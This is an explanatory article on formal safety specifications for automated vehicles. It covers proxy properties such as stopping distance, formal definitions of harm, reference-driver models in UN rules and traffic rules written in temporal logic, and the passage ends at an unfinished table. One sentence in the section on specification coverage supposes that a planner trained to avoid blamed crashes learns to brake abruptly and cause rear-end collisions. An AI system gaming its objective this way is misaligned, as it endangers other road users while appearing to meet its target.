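# Formal safety requirements for autonomous vehicles and the use of verified proxy properties as partial assurance

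## What a safety requirement is and what a proof can show

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task in an autonomous vehicle, including steering, braking and watching the road, without a human driver. The engineers who build an ADS and the authorities who decide whether it may go on sale need evidence that it is safe. Test drives and crash records provide some of this evidence, and mathematics can provide more. A formal safety requirement is a condition on the vehicle's behaviour, written precisely enough for a computer to check. For some of these requirements, engineers can prove that a mathematical model of the vehicle never violates them.

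Nobody has written a formal condition that means "this car will not hurt anyone". Engineers instead use proxy properties, which are precise, checkable conditions that stand in for avoiding harm in a defined class of situations, such as "keep at least this distance from the car in front". A proof of a proxy property gives partial assurance, which means justified confidence in some aspects of safety and an explicit statement of the aspects it does not cover. This practice is still unusual in industry. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) report in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that most industrial projects describe what a system should do in carefully worded prose, with a few exceptions such as a driverless airport shuttle.

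### The driving system and where it may drive

Every automated driving system (ADS) has an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, leaves these limits to the manufacturer. It lists rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, road type and geographical area among the conditions that the system must recognise. When the vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, it must bring itself to a safe stop. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses the term ADS for levels 3 to 5 of its driving automation scale; at the lower levels, a human still has to watch the road.

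Engineers usually divide the system into three stages. Sensing builds a picture of the surroundings from cameras, radar and other instruments. Planning chooses what to do, such as slowing down or changing lane. Acting turns that choice into steering, braking and acceleration.

Even a simple instruction for an autonomous car involves sensing, decision-making and control. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To check it, an engineer has to reason about what a pedestrian looks like in the sensor signals, what the car should decide, and how the brakes carry out that decision. Each stage needs its own kind of description. Leahy and colleagues argue that a check within one stage may be feasible, but a claim about the whole car is much harder to check because it covers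 all the stages and how they connect.

The car can endanger the pedestrian through a fault or through a bad driving decision. Functional safety is about preventing harm from faults, such as a failed brake controller or a bug that freezes the planning software, and the car industry has a long-established standard for it, ISO 26262. Nominal safety is about whether the driving decisions are sound when nothing is faulty. It fails if every component works as its makers intended and the planner still decides to pass a wavering pedestrian at full speed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car with perfect functional safety can still crash into everything around it because its decision logic is bad. The proofs that matter most for the pedestrian concern nominal safety.

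A camera system can work exactly as built and still fail to recognise a person in the rain. No component has broken, and the planner may have chosen a sensible action given the camera's output. The European Commission uses a separate term, operational safety, for hazards that arise without a fault, including missed detections, fog and glare, and foreseeable mistakes by passengers or other road users.

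### From a goal to a specification

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or avoid, and most are written in ordinary language. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The January draft, summarised in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), used the phrase "a competent and careful human driver". A driving examiner can apply that phrase, but a computer cannot because nothing in the car's data corresponds to "careful".

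A numerical safety requirement can be precise but impractical to check directly. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a system that must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Checking this directly would require running an unverified system on the road for a very long time and counting its accidents. Engineers of conventional machines therefore derive requirements for the sensors, control system and actuators that, if all of them hold, achieve the target accident rate. Leahy and colleagues regard this refinement as an open problem for autonomous systems, since someone must also show that the derived requirements are correct and that none is missing.

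A specification is a requirement written in a formal language so that a machine can check whether a given behaviour meets it. For the car and the pedestrian, the goal is "do not hurt the pedestrian". A usable proxy is "always be able to stop within the clear distance ahead". The clear distance is the length of road in front of the car that the sensors report as empty.

The proxy turns into arithmetic quite easily. Let the car travel at speed v, in metres per second. It needs some time to respond before the brakes bite, say 0.5 s, and covers 0.5 × v metres in that time. It then brakes at, say, 6 m/s², which takes a further v² / (2 × 6) metres. If c is the clear distance, the specification is that at every moment

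0.5v + v²/12 ≤ c.

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the left side comes to about 7 m of response and 16 m of braking, 23 m in all. At 30 km/h it is about 10 m. The braking part grows with the square of the speed, so a modest difference in speed matters a great deal to a person who steps off the kerb 10 m in front of the car:

| Speed of the car | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching a person who steps out 10 m ahead |
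|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10.0 m | stops just short |
| 40 km/h | 15.8 m | about 30 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 23.0 m | about 45 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 31.5 m | about 58 km/h |

These figures depend on the assumed deceleration and response time. The European Commission also assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s² for most vehicles when it sets the conditions under which an ADS must avoid a person who starts to cross. But it allows only 0.1 s before braking begins and 0.3 s for the brakes to reach full force, which gives thresholds of about 20 m from 50 km/h and 8 m from 30 km/h. The 50 km/h threshold is about 3 m shorter than the earlier figure, entirely because of the shorter response time.

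In computer science, "safety" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. The stopping rule is a safety property, so a car that never moves satisfies it. Sogokon and colleagues explain that specifications therefore often combine the two kinds, for example by requiring a vehicle to reach its destination and avoid every obstacle on the way.

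### Testing samples, and proof covers a model

The obvious way to find out whether the car obeys the stopping rule is to run it in chosen situations and record what happens. Such testing can be very effective at finding faults. In *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) describe testing a real vehicle's driving software with a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car and hesitates on the way, a situation close to the one at the kerb. They wrote the situation as a short program that left some details open, so that the pedestrian might, for example, walk between 4 and 7 m and then hesitate for between 1 and 3 s. Their software drew more than 1,000 cases from these ranges, simulated each one and checked it against formal safety properties, which several dozen cases violated. The team then repeated representative cases on a test track with the actual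 car and a robotic dummy, and got several unsafe runs and one collision.

A thousand cases are only a sample. Even if all of them had gone well, a hesitation of 2.37 s after a walk of 5.1 m might still have ended badly, because nobody had tested that combination. Driving on public roads has the same weakness, and learning anything about rare crashes that way takes an enormous number of miles.

Formal verification instead proves that every behaviour of a model meets the specification. The model is a mathematical description of the car, its software and its surroundings. A very small model is enough for the stopping rule. The car moves along a straight road, begins to brake within 0.5 s without speeding up in the meantime, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or harder. Nothing enters the clear stretch of road. The car covers at most 0.5v metres during the response and at most v²/12 metres under braking.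 If the inequality holds when the car starts to respond, the sum of these distances is no more than c, so the car stops inside the clear stretch. The proof covers every speed and every clear distance at once, including combinations that no test engineer would think of trying.

The word "always" in the rule means that the planner must never choose an action after which the inequality fails a moment later. Small omissions in the model matter too. If the car is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the need to stop arises, and keeps accelerating during the half-second response, it needs nearly 26 m to stop from 50 km/h instead of 23 m. The proof above assumes that this does not happen. If an engineer forgot that assumption, the proof would still be valid, but the car would stop almost 3 m too late in this case.

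As Sogokon and colleagues point out, a safety proof depends on a formula that captures what people meant by the requirement and a model that is faithful to the real machine. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how easily a model can be unfaithful, in an argument about simulators that also applies to the models used in proofs. A simulator might predict the accident rate of one driving policy almost exactly. Engineers then change the policy, and the new one, with a probability of one in a hundred million, makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may well contain no drivers who react that way, since the old policy never gave them a reason to, so its accuracy on the old policy is no evidence that it will be accurate on the new one.

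Differences between a simulator and the real world are a good reason to distrust a simulation that finds no failures, but a much weaker reason to ignore one that does. In track tests, Fremont and colleagues saw marked differences between the paths of the simulated and the real car, yet the simulation had led them to situations in which the real car was unsafe. A successful proof warrants the same caution as a simulation that finds no failures. Testing and proof are therefore complementary, since a proof rules out whole classes of failure in the model and tests can reveal where the car behaves differently from the model.

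Scale also limits what a proof can cover. Fremont and colleagues judged in 2021 that existing verification methods could not handle complete systems with complex machine-learned perception. The usual workaround is to prove something about part of the system and write down what that part needs from the rest.

### What the stopping rule leaves out

An assumption is a condition on the sensors, the vehicle, the road or other road users that must hold for a proof to apply. Fremont and colleagues recommend writing assumptions into a contract, which specifies what the designers expect of the environment and what the system must do if those expectations hold. For the stopping rule, the contract requires the car to stop within the clear distance. The list of assumptions is longer, and if any of them fails, the pedestrian could be harmed even though the proof is correct.

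The inequality assumes that the clear distance c is correct. If the sensors miss a pedestrian already in the road 12 m ahead, the software may use a clear distance of 60 m. The inequality easily holds for 60 m, but the car hits the pedestrian.

On ice, a car cannot brake as hard as the proof assumes. At 2 m/s², it needs about 55 m to stop from 50 km/h, more than twice the distance in the proof. The European Commission applies its own thresholds in all weather, although the formula behind them assumes braking at 6 m/s². At ordinary speeds, a car on ice could not meet them by braking. A manufacturer could exclude icy roads from the operational design domain, but the system would then have to recognise ice before it needs to brake.

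A car can follow the stopping rule and still hit the pedestrian at the kerb. While the person stands on the pavement, the lane is empty and the rule allows the car to pass at 50 km/h. If the person steps out 10 m ahead, the clear distance drops instantly from 60 m to 10 m, and nothing the car does can restore the inequality. This can happen even when the sensors work, the road is dry, and the planner follows the rule throughout. An engineer could tighten the rule by treating the road beside every pedestrian as occupied, but the car would then crawl along any busy street. The European Commission accepts a similar limit in its 2022 text. The ADS must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, at car speeds up to 60 km/h. If the pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction, the ADS need only reduce the speed at impact by 20 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car in the example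 would need about 17 m of warning to achieve that reduction.

Lastly, the rule covers only the road in front. A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian may stop in time but be hit from behind, injuring people in both vehicles. No rule for the car's own behaviour can completely prevent this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car with other vehicles on all sides. Whatever it does, one of them could still hit it. They conclude that it is impossible to guarantee no accidents, and their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims only for a car that never causes an accident.

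Engineers can choose a proxy that matters for safety, such as the ability to stop, and prove that it holds for a model of the car. They list every assumption in the proof and look for separate evidence that each one holds on the roads in question, such as tests of the detector, measurements of the brakes, and a program that checks for ice during the drive. They then claim only what the proof and that evidence support. For the car at the kerb, the claim is that it will stop in time for anything its sensors detect within the clear distance, provided that the road has enough grip and nobody enters that distance too late for the car to stop.

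## Why "cause no harm" is hard to write as a requirement

The stopping rule is a proxy that leaves the pedestrian unprotected in several situations, but the real goal is hard to write as a specification. No car can obey the requirement "never be in a collision". "Never cause harm" needs a definition of harm that people will accept, and "drive with reasonable care" depends on social norms that nobody has written down in full.

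### A ban on collisions

A ban on collisions is easy to formalise: the space that the car occupies must never overlap the space that another object occupies. But other drivers can make a collision unavoidable for any car. Suppose the boxed-in car described by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is doing 100 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway, level with a car 1 m to its left, and both are 4.5 m long. If the other car drifts towards it at 1 m/s, their sides will touch in one second. To escape by braking, the automated car must drop back 4.5 m relative to its neighbour in that time, but even full braking at 6 m/s² with no response time drops it back only 3 m (½ × 6 × 1²). Braking also brings it closer to the car behind, and steering away means hitting the vehicle on the right. Parking the car would not rule out a collision either, because another driver could hit it.

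Every design fails a "cause no harm" requirement, so checking against it cannot distinguish a careful car from a reckless one. An engineer can make the requirement achievable by adding assumptions about other drivers, for example that nobody moves into an occupied lane. A proof that the car meets the requirement would then hold only while other drivers behave as assumed.

The ban also treats all collisions alike. A car that clips a traffic cone to avoid a cyclist breaks the rule just as a car that hits the cyclist does. Sometimes a collision is the best option left, and a sensible requirement has to allow it. People care about whether someone is injured and whether the car caused the injury.

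### Causing harm

Philosophers have long tried to define harm, and at least one has suggested replacing the concept with less problematic ones. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a formal definition, partly because an autonomous system has no informal sense of harm to rely on.

They illustrate the difficulty with a car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway. The car's design allows a human 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is only 8 seconds away. The software therefore does not alert Bob, who is in the driver's seat, and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, but if the car had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary vehicle and injured both drivers much more severely. Bob says that the car harmed him and that, with a warning, he could have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt.

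A familiar test for harm is whether the person would have been better off without the action. Bob would have been worse off if the car had done nothing, so on this test the car did not harm him. But the test misses some harms. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball strikes his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on this test the heart attack did him no harm. The test also counts too much as harm. It implies that someone who considers giving a friend a set of golf clubs, and then keeps them, has harmed the friend.

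Beckers and colleagues start instead from a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how each one depends on the others. In Bob's case, the variables record whether a stationary vehicle is present, whether the software steers, whether the car hits the fence and whether it hits the vehicle. Hitting the fence prevents hitting the vehicle. Each outcome has a utility, which is a number for how good it is for Bob: 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 for the injury from the fence and 0 for the worse injury from the vehicle. The model also includes a default utility d, which is roughly what Bob could reasonably expect. The car's action harms Bob if two conditions hold:

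1. Bob's outcome has a lower utility than d.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. The test is to change the action in the model and see what follows, optionally holding other variables at their actual values. The car never actually hit the stationary vehicle. If that fact is held fixed and the steering is removed, Bob is unhurt, so steering into the fence rather than doing nothing caused his injury. With d = 1, both conditions hold, so the car harmed him.

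The heart attack case supports holding that fact fixed, even though doing so may seem unjustified because the car would have hit the vehicle without the steering. The same step gives the right answer there, since the cannonball did not in fact kill the man, and if we hold that fixed, he survives without the heart attack.

The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified, using a stronger notion that Beckers and colleagues call strict harm. Strict harm also requires that the alternative would actually have turned out at least as well for Bob. Doing nothing would have given him a utility of 0, which is worse than the 0.5 he got, so the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Bob can reply that the model leaves out the option of alerting him. If he is right about his driving skills, that option gives a utility of 1, and the car strictly harmed him. If he would have hit the vehicle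 even after an alert, the manufacturer can still argue that the harm was justified.

The verdict therefore depends on which options the model includes. It also depends on the default. Because the default differs, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. In Bob's case, someone could argue that a person 8 seconds away from a stationary vehicle cannot expect to escape unhurt, and set d at 0.5. Bob's utility is then no lower than the default, so the car did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it lets people state exactly what they disagree about.

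That helps in a dispute after a crash, but an engineer has to set the options and defaults before the drive, for situations nobody has seen yet. The definition also applies to a finished episode, when everyone knows what the car hit and how badly Bob was hurt, but a planner has to act on predictions of both. Computation is a smaller worry because, although deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, Beckers and colleagues expect practical models to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility.

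A rival definition by Richens, Beard and Thompson compares what someone did with a default action, such as following clinical guidelines. Beckers and colleagues object that, under this definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare, terrible allergic reaction has done no harm. Similarly, if obeying the traffic code were the default action, a car that obeyed it would not count as harming anyone it hit.

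A much narrower rule about harm is easier to formalise. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, suggest one for unavoidable crashes. Once the software predicts that the car will injure someone, it must not choose a manoeuvre that injures anyone who was not already in danger. Bob's car obeys this rule, because Bob was already in danger and hitting the fence hurts nobody else. A car about to hit a tree must not swerve into a pedestrian, even if that would save several passengers. Koopman and Widen accept that the rule may not minimise total harm, but they consider it defensible until people agree on something better. The rule covers only the last moments before a crash and does not require the car to avoid getting into that position.

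### Reasonable care and average risk

The law often judges drivers by whether they were negligent. Koopman and Widen define negligence as failing to show the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have shown in the same circumstances. A jury can apply this standard because its members know how people drive. Leahy and colleagues point out that behaviour that is obviously reasonable to a human is very difficult to write as requirements for a machine. The RSS model translates part of a driver's duty of care into formulas, but many everyday judgements are hard to capture.

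Koopman and Widen describe one such judgement in an example based on a robotaxi crash. An automated car is waiting at night to turn across oncoming traffic when a speeding car approaches in a turn-only lane. The automated car calculates that the other driver must slow down to turn, and starts its own turn. The other driver goes straight on, the automated car makes an emergency stop in that driver's path, and they collide. The company could argue that the crash was mostly the other driver's fault, because that driver was speeding and ignored the lane marking. But the automated car could have waited a few seconds for the other car to pass. Koopman and Widen want computer drivers to account for foreseeable rule-breaking of this kind, and for what might happen after an emergency stop.

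Because care is hard to specify, car companies often use a statistical goal instead, which is to cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. A German government ethics commission adopted a version of this goal in 2017, holding that authorities should not license automated systems unless the systems can be expected to cause less harm than human driving. The commission called this a positive balance of risks. Koopman and Widen accept that meeting the goal is necessary for safety but argue that it is not sufficient.

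One difficulty is choosing which human drivers to use for comparison. A new automated car on empty city streets in good weather faces much less danger than the average human driver, because people also drive 12-year-old cars, on snowy country roads, and sometimes while drunk. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A company could therefore appear to have made driving several times safer just by operating on safe roads.

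The comparison can also hide a bad computer driver if the car has good safety features. Suppose a fleet of automated cars has 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, but only because the cars have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver might still be worse than a human driving the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the braking system makes up for the extra danger from the computer driver.

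A reduction in deaths may still be unacceptable if the remaining deaths fall on particular groups. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves total fatalities, but every person it kills is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The pedestrians would bear a new risk so that other people could be safer. Koopman and Widen want manufacturers to minimise such transfers of risk, especially to vulnerable groups.

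Average risk also doesn't measure negligence in a particular case. If a computer driver runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing, a good overall record is no defence. Koopman and Widen write that a person who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". They would hold the computer driver to the same standard as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible.

Counting only the crashes for which the automated car is to blame would be a mistake, however. Robotaxis that often brake for no visible reason might be in twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers, with the driver behind at fault every time. Koopman and Widen therefore want automated cars to do better than human drivers both on crashes they cause and on all crashes.

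The goal of causing fewer deaths than human drivers is hard to verify formally because average risk is a property of a whole fleet over many miles. A single journey cannot show whether a car met that goal, but a computer can check the record of one journey for a specific negligent act, such as running a red light. Rules against such acts are therefore much easier to formalise, although obeying all of them would not guarantee that a car meets the statistical goal.

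### How regulators state the goal

Regulators have mostly kept the broad terms. According to Koopman and Widen, the usual criterion in the United States and the European Union is the absence of unreasonable risk. In Britain, risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which roughly means reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Both criteria allow some risk and depend on someone's judgement of what is reasonable.

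The new UN rules also require evidence of no unreasonable risk. Countries held two votes on identical sets of rules on 24 June 2026, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains. In one, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Under that agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong to a separate 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals. Under it, the text is a template that each country may adopt in its own law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

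The regulation under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to the draft, numbered UN Regulation No. 185. It will take effect unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN officials expect it to enter into force in January 2027.

The UN text includes some specific duties, such as obeying traffic laws and avoiding collisions with "safety-relevant objects", a term that presumably excludes plastic bags. But it relies mainly on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale, and a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough). It relies less on strict pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

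The text does not mathematically define the competent and careful human driver that the system must match. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the official guidance that treats the phrase as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they interpret it and could use a formula for a reference driver, an analysis of good driving behaviour, or both. The guidance would not treat any one approach as better. A manufacturer could therefore offer a proof of a proxy property as evidence, but would also have to convince the authority that the property is relevant to how a careful human drives.

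China announced a mandatory national standard on 4 August 2026 that takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers cars, buses and trucks with level 3 or level 4 automation, but not automated parking. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on test sites and on roads. Level 3 vehicles must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. In January, China's representative told the UN working group that the national rules built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions.

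Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The first aim is stricter in one respect, because a fleet could meet the second just by being safer than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. The Act leaves the details to the principles, and the government asked for evidence on them in June 2025. At that time, it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Koopman and Widen note that the Law Commission's 2022 report, which led to the Act, also recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

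### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

An older and much narrower UN rule does define the careful driver mathematically. Since 2021, Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. According to its introduction, as reproduced on the car-industry website MarkLines, the system "shall not endanger" its occupants or any other road users. Taken literally, this is as impossible to meet as a ban on collisions. The detailed provisions set a more achievable standard. The system must avoid "reasonably preventable" collisions, which the regulation identifies by simulating a skilled and attentive human driver (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024, *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*).

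Some provisions set simple numerical limits. The copy of the regulation on the legal database Lexploria includes a minimum following distance, equal to the car's speed multiplied by a time gap. The time gap rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, where the distance is 26.7 m. Another car can cut in and suddenly leave less than that distance, and the regulation then needs a test for whether a crash was preventable.

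A reference driver is a formula for what a careful human could have avoided. Regulation 157 includes two. The first, which Japan developed, assumes that the driver notices a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 m from its normal path in its lane. The driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk, and treats the cut-in as dangerous if the cars would collide within 2 s at their current speeds. The driver takes another 0.75 s to start braking. The deceleration then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s².

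Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h cuts in ahead of it. The gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. To avoid a crash, the reference driver has to match the other car's speed before the gap disappears:

| Stage | Duration | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
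| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

If the gap is 11 m when the other car starts to cut in, the reference driver avoids a crash with 1 m to spare. This benchmark therefore counts a crash in this case as preventable and requires the automated car to avoid it. If the gap is 8 m, the reference driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 18 km/h, so the benchmark counts the crash as unpreventable and does not require the automated car to avoid it.

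A computer can react much faster than this driver. With the response time and braking that the European Commission assumes for pedestrian crossings, a car would need a gap of only about 4 m, so it could easily avoid the crash at 8 m. An automated car can therefore meet a human benchmark and still have a crash that its hardware could have prevented.

The second reference driver is the Fuzzy Safety Model. Fuzzy logic allows a statement such as "this gap is dangerous" to be partly true. The model compares the gap with two distances: one at which gentle braking would be enough even if the car in front braked hard, and a shorter one at which only emergency braking would be enough. It brakes harder as the gap shrinks between these distances, so it can start slowing down before the situation becomes an emergency, as a careful driver might. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements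 of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes how the regulation uses both models to separate preventable from unpreventable crashes in three types of motorway situation.

The models sometimes give different answers about which crashes a driver could have prevented. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained software to control another vehicle in a simulation and provoke crashes with an automated car. They then checked the crashes against the Fuzzy Safety Model, the Japanese model and a driver based on RSS. In city traffic, the Fuzzy Safety Model would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes, the Japanese model 79.7% and the RSS driver 97.1%. All three would have avoided 73.8%, and none would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether the automated car was at fault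 depends on the choice of model. The software created these crashes to be avoidable, so the percentages are not estimates for real roads. But they show that "a careful driver" can mean quite different things even when defined by a formula.

The benchmarks also fit some roads better than others. When Xiao and colleagues applied their software to roundabouts, the Fuzzy Safety Model could avoid only 57.5% of the crashes. They suggest that braking in a straight line resolves fewer conflicts when vehicles approach on curves. The models don't always match the human drivers they represent. In near-crashes recorded in ordinary traffic, one of the two models in the regulation generally brakes later than the real drivers.

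### How much a specification can cover

Reference drivers are precise, but they cover only a few types of situation. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, arrange safety specifications for AI systems on a scale from no specification at all to one that covers everything humans might want. The scale belongs to a wider proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, in which a verifier checks the system against a specification and a model of the world. The table adds an illustration from driving for each level:

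| Level | Type of specification | Illustration from driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Engineers train a car to imitate human drivers and set no safety condition |
| 1 | Human judges assess safety by intuition | Passengers rate how safe a ride felt |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | An AI model decides whether a manoeuvre was "careful" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The stopping rule |
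| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | "Give way to pedestrians", with a network deciding who is a pedestrian |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and humans audit | An AI-written formal traffic code that experts check piece by piece |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of harm that covers all driving |
| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Nothing yet |

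Most of the formal driving rules so far belong at level 3. The stopping rule, a minimum following distance and a reference driver for cut-ins are hand-written conditions for limited situations. A rule moves to level 4 if its meaning depends on a learned component, such as a network that decides whether a shape at the kerb is a person. Beckers and colleagues' definition could form part of a level 6 specification, but someone would still have to supply the options, utilities and defaults for every traffic situation.

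Dalrymple and colleagues' example for autonomous vehicles is a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others. The rules can take different mathematical forms, including limits on probabilities and conditions on how events unfold over time. If protecting people ranks above avoiding objects, the car should hit the cone rather than the cyclist. A backup system would maintain a smaller set of core rules when the car leaves the situations it was designed for.

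They also argue that it can be easier to specify what the whole vehicle should do than what each component should do. Nobody can write a formula over camera pixels that is true exactly when the image contains a pedestrian, but an engineer can use positions on the road to specify that the car must not touch a pedestrian. A simulator has every position, so it can check this rule directly. On a real road, the car still depends on its sensors to locate people.

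Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies can fail under strong optimisation, even when they track harm well in ordinary use. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. For example, a planner trained only to avoid crashes for which it would be blamed might learn to brake abruptly whenever it was slightly uncertain, causing rear-end collisions for which the drivers behind would be blamed. A rule against unnecessary hard braking would help, but engineers would have to define which braking is unnecessary.

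## Writing traffic rules in temporal logic

Traffic codes are an obvious source of driving rules because legislators and courts have already decided what drivers must do in many situations, but they wrote those rules for human readers. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which many countries base their traffic law, requires a driver to stay "at a sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front to avoid hitting it if it suddenly slows or stops. As Rizaldi (2019) notes in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, an engineer cannot check a car against this rule without knowing how large a sufficient distance is. An automated check also requires a definition of which vehicle counts as being in front and a time limit for correcting a lapse.

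### Always, eventually and by how much

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or within a set time. Its building blocks are propositions that are true or false at each moment, such as "the light is red". Operators connect the moments of a journey:

- always(p) means that p holds at every moment from now on.
- eventually(p) means that p holds now or at some later moment.
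- once(p) means that p holds now or held at some earlier moment.
- p ⟹ q means that if p holds, q must hold too.

A time bound in brackets narrows the period, so eventually[0,3](p) means that p holds at some moment in the next three seconds. Linear temporal logic, which Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) used in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, has no such bounds. It can express the order of events but not how long they last. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff therefore chose metric temporal logic, which adds the bounds, for *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Their rule for a stop sign is roughly:

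always( the car passes the stop line ⟹ once( always[0,3]( the line is less than 1 m ahead and the car is stationary ) ) )

A driver breaks this rule by rolling over the line at walking pace or by stopping for only two seconds. The researchers chose the values of three seconds and one metre themselves.

A yes-or-no verdict is of limited use to a planner, because a car that misses by a centimetre gets the same answer as one that misses by 10 m. Signal temporal logic builds its propositions from inequalities over measured quantities, and gives each formula a number called its robustness. A positive number means that the car meets the rule, a negative one that it breaks it, and the size is the margin. The calculation follows the structure of the formula, as Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) set out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*:

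| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 50 km/h | 50 minus the speed |
| not p | the robustness of p with its sign reversed |
| p and q | the smaller of the two values |
| p or q | the larger of the two values |
| always(p) | the smallest value of p over the period |
| eventually(p) | the largest value of p over the period |

If a car drives at 42, then 48, then 53 km/h, its margins under a 50 km/h limit are 8, 2 and −3 km/h. The robustness of "always speed ≤ 50" is the smallest margin, −3 km/h. A planner can use this number to search for a better trajectory, but it ignores how long a violation lasts. A car that is 3 km/h too fast for one second scores the same as one that is 3 km/h too fast for an hour. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration. If a rule covers both distance and speed, an engineer must also put metres and kilometres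 per hour on a common scale before comparing them.

### A safe-distance rule in full

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway rules into temporal logic. They first collected the relevant law, including court decisions, and restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. They then defined the terms and combined them into a formula.

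Their restated safe-distance rule is that a car must stay far enough behind the vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if they suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and takes away that distance, the car has a fixed time to restore it. The formula has to hold for every other vehicle within sensor range:

always( the other vehicle is in the car's lane and in front of it, and not once[0,3]( the other vehicle starts to cut in ) ⟹ the car keeps a safe distance )

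"Starts to cut in" is itself a small temporal formula, which is true when the vehicle is cutting in now and was not a moment before. For three seconds after that, the condition on the left is false, so the rule requires nothing. Then the rule applies as usual.

To make the formula work, the team had to settle several questions that the Convention leaves open:

| Open question | Choice |
|---|---|
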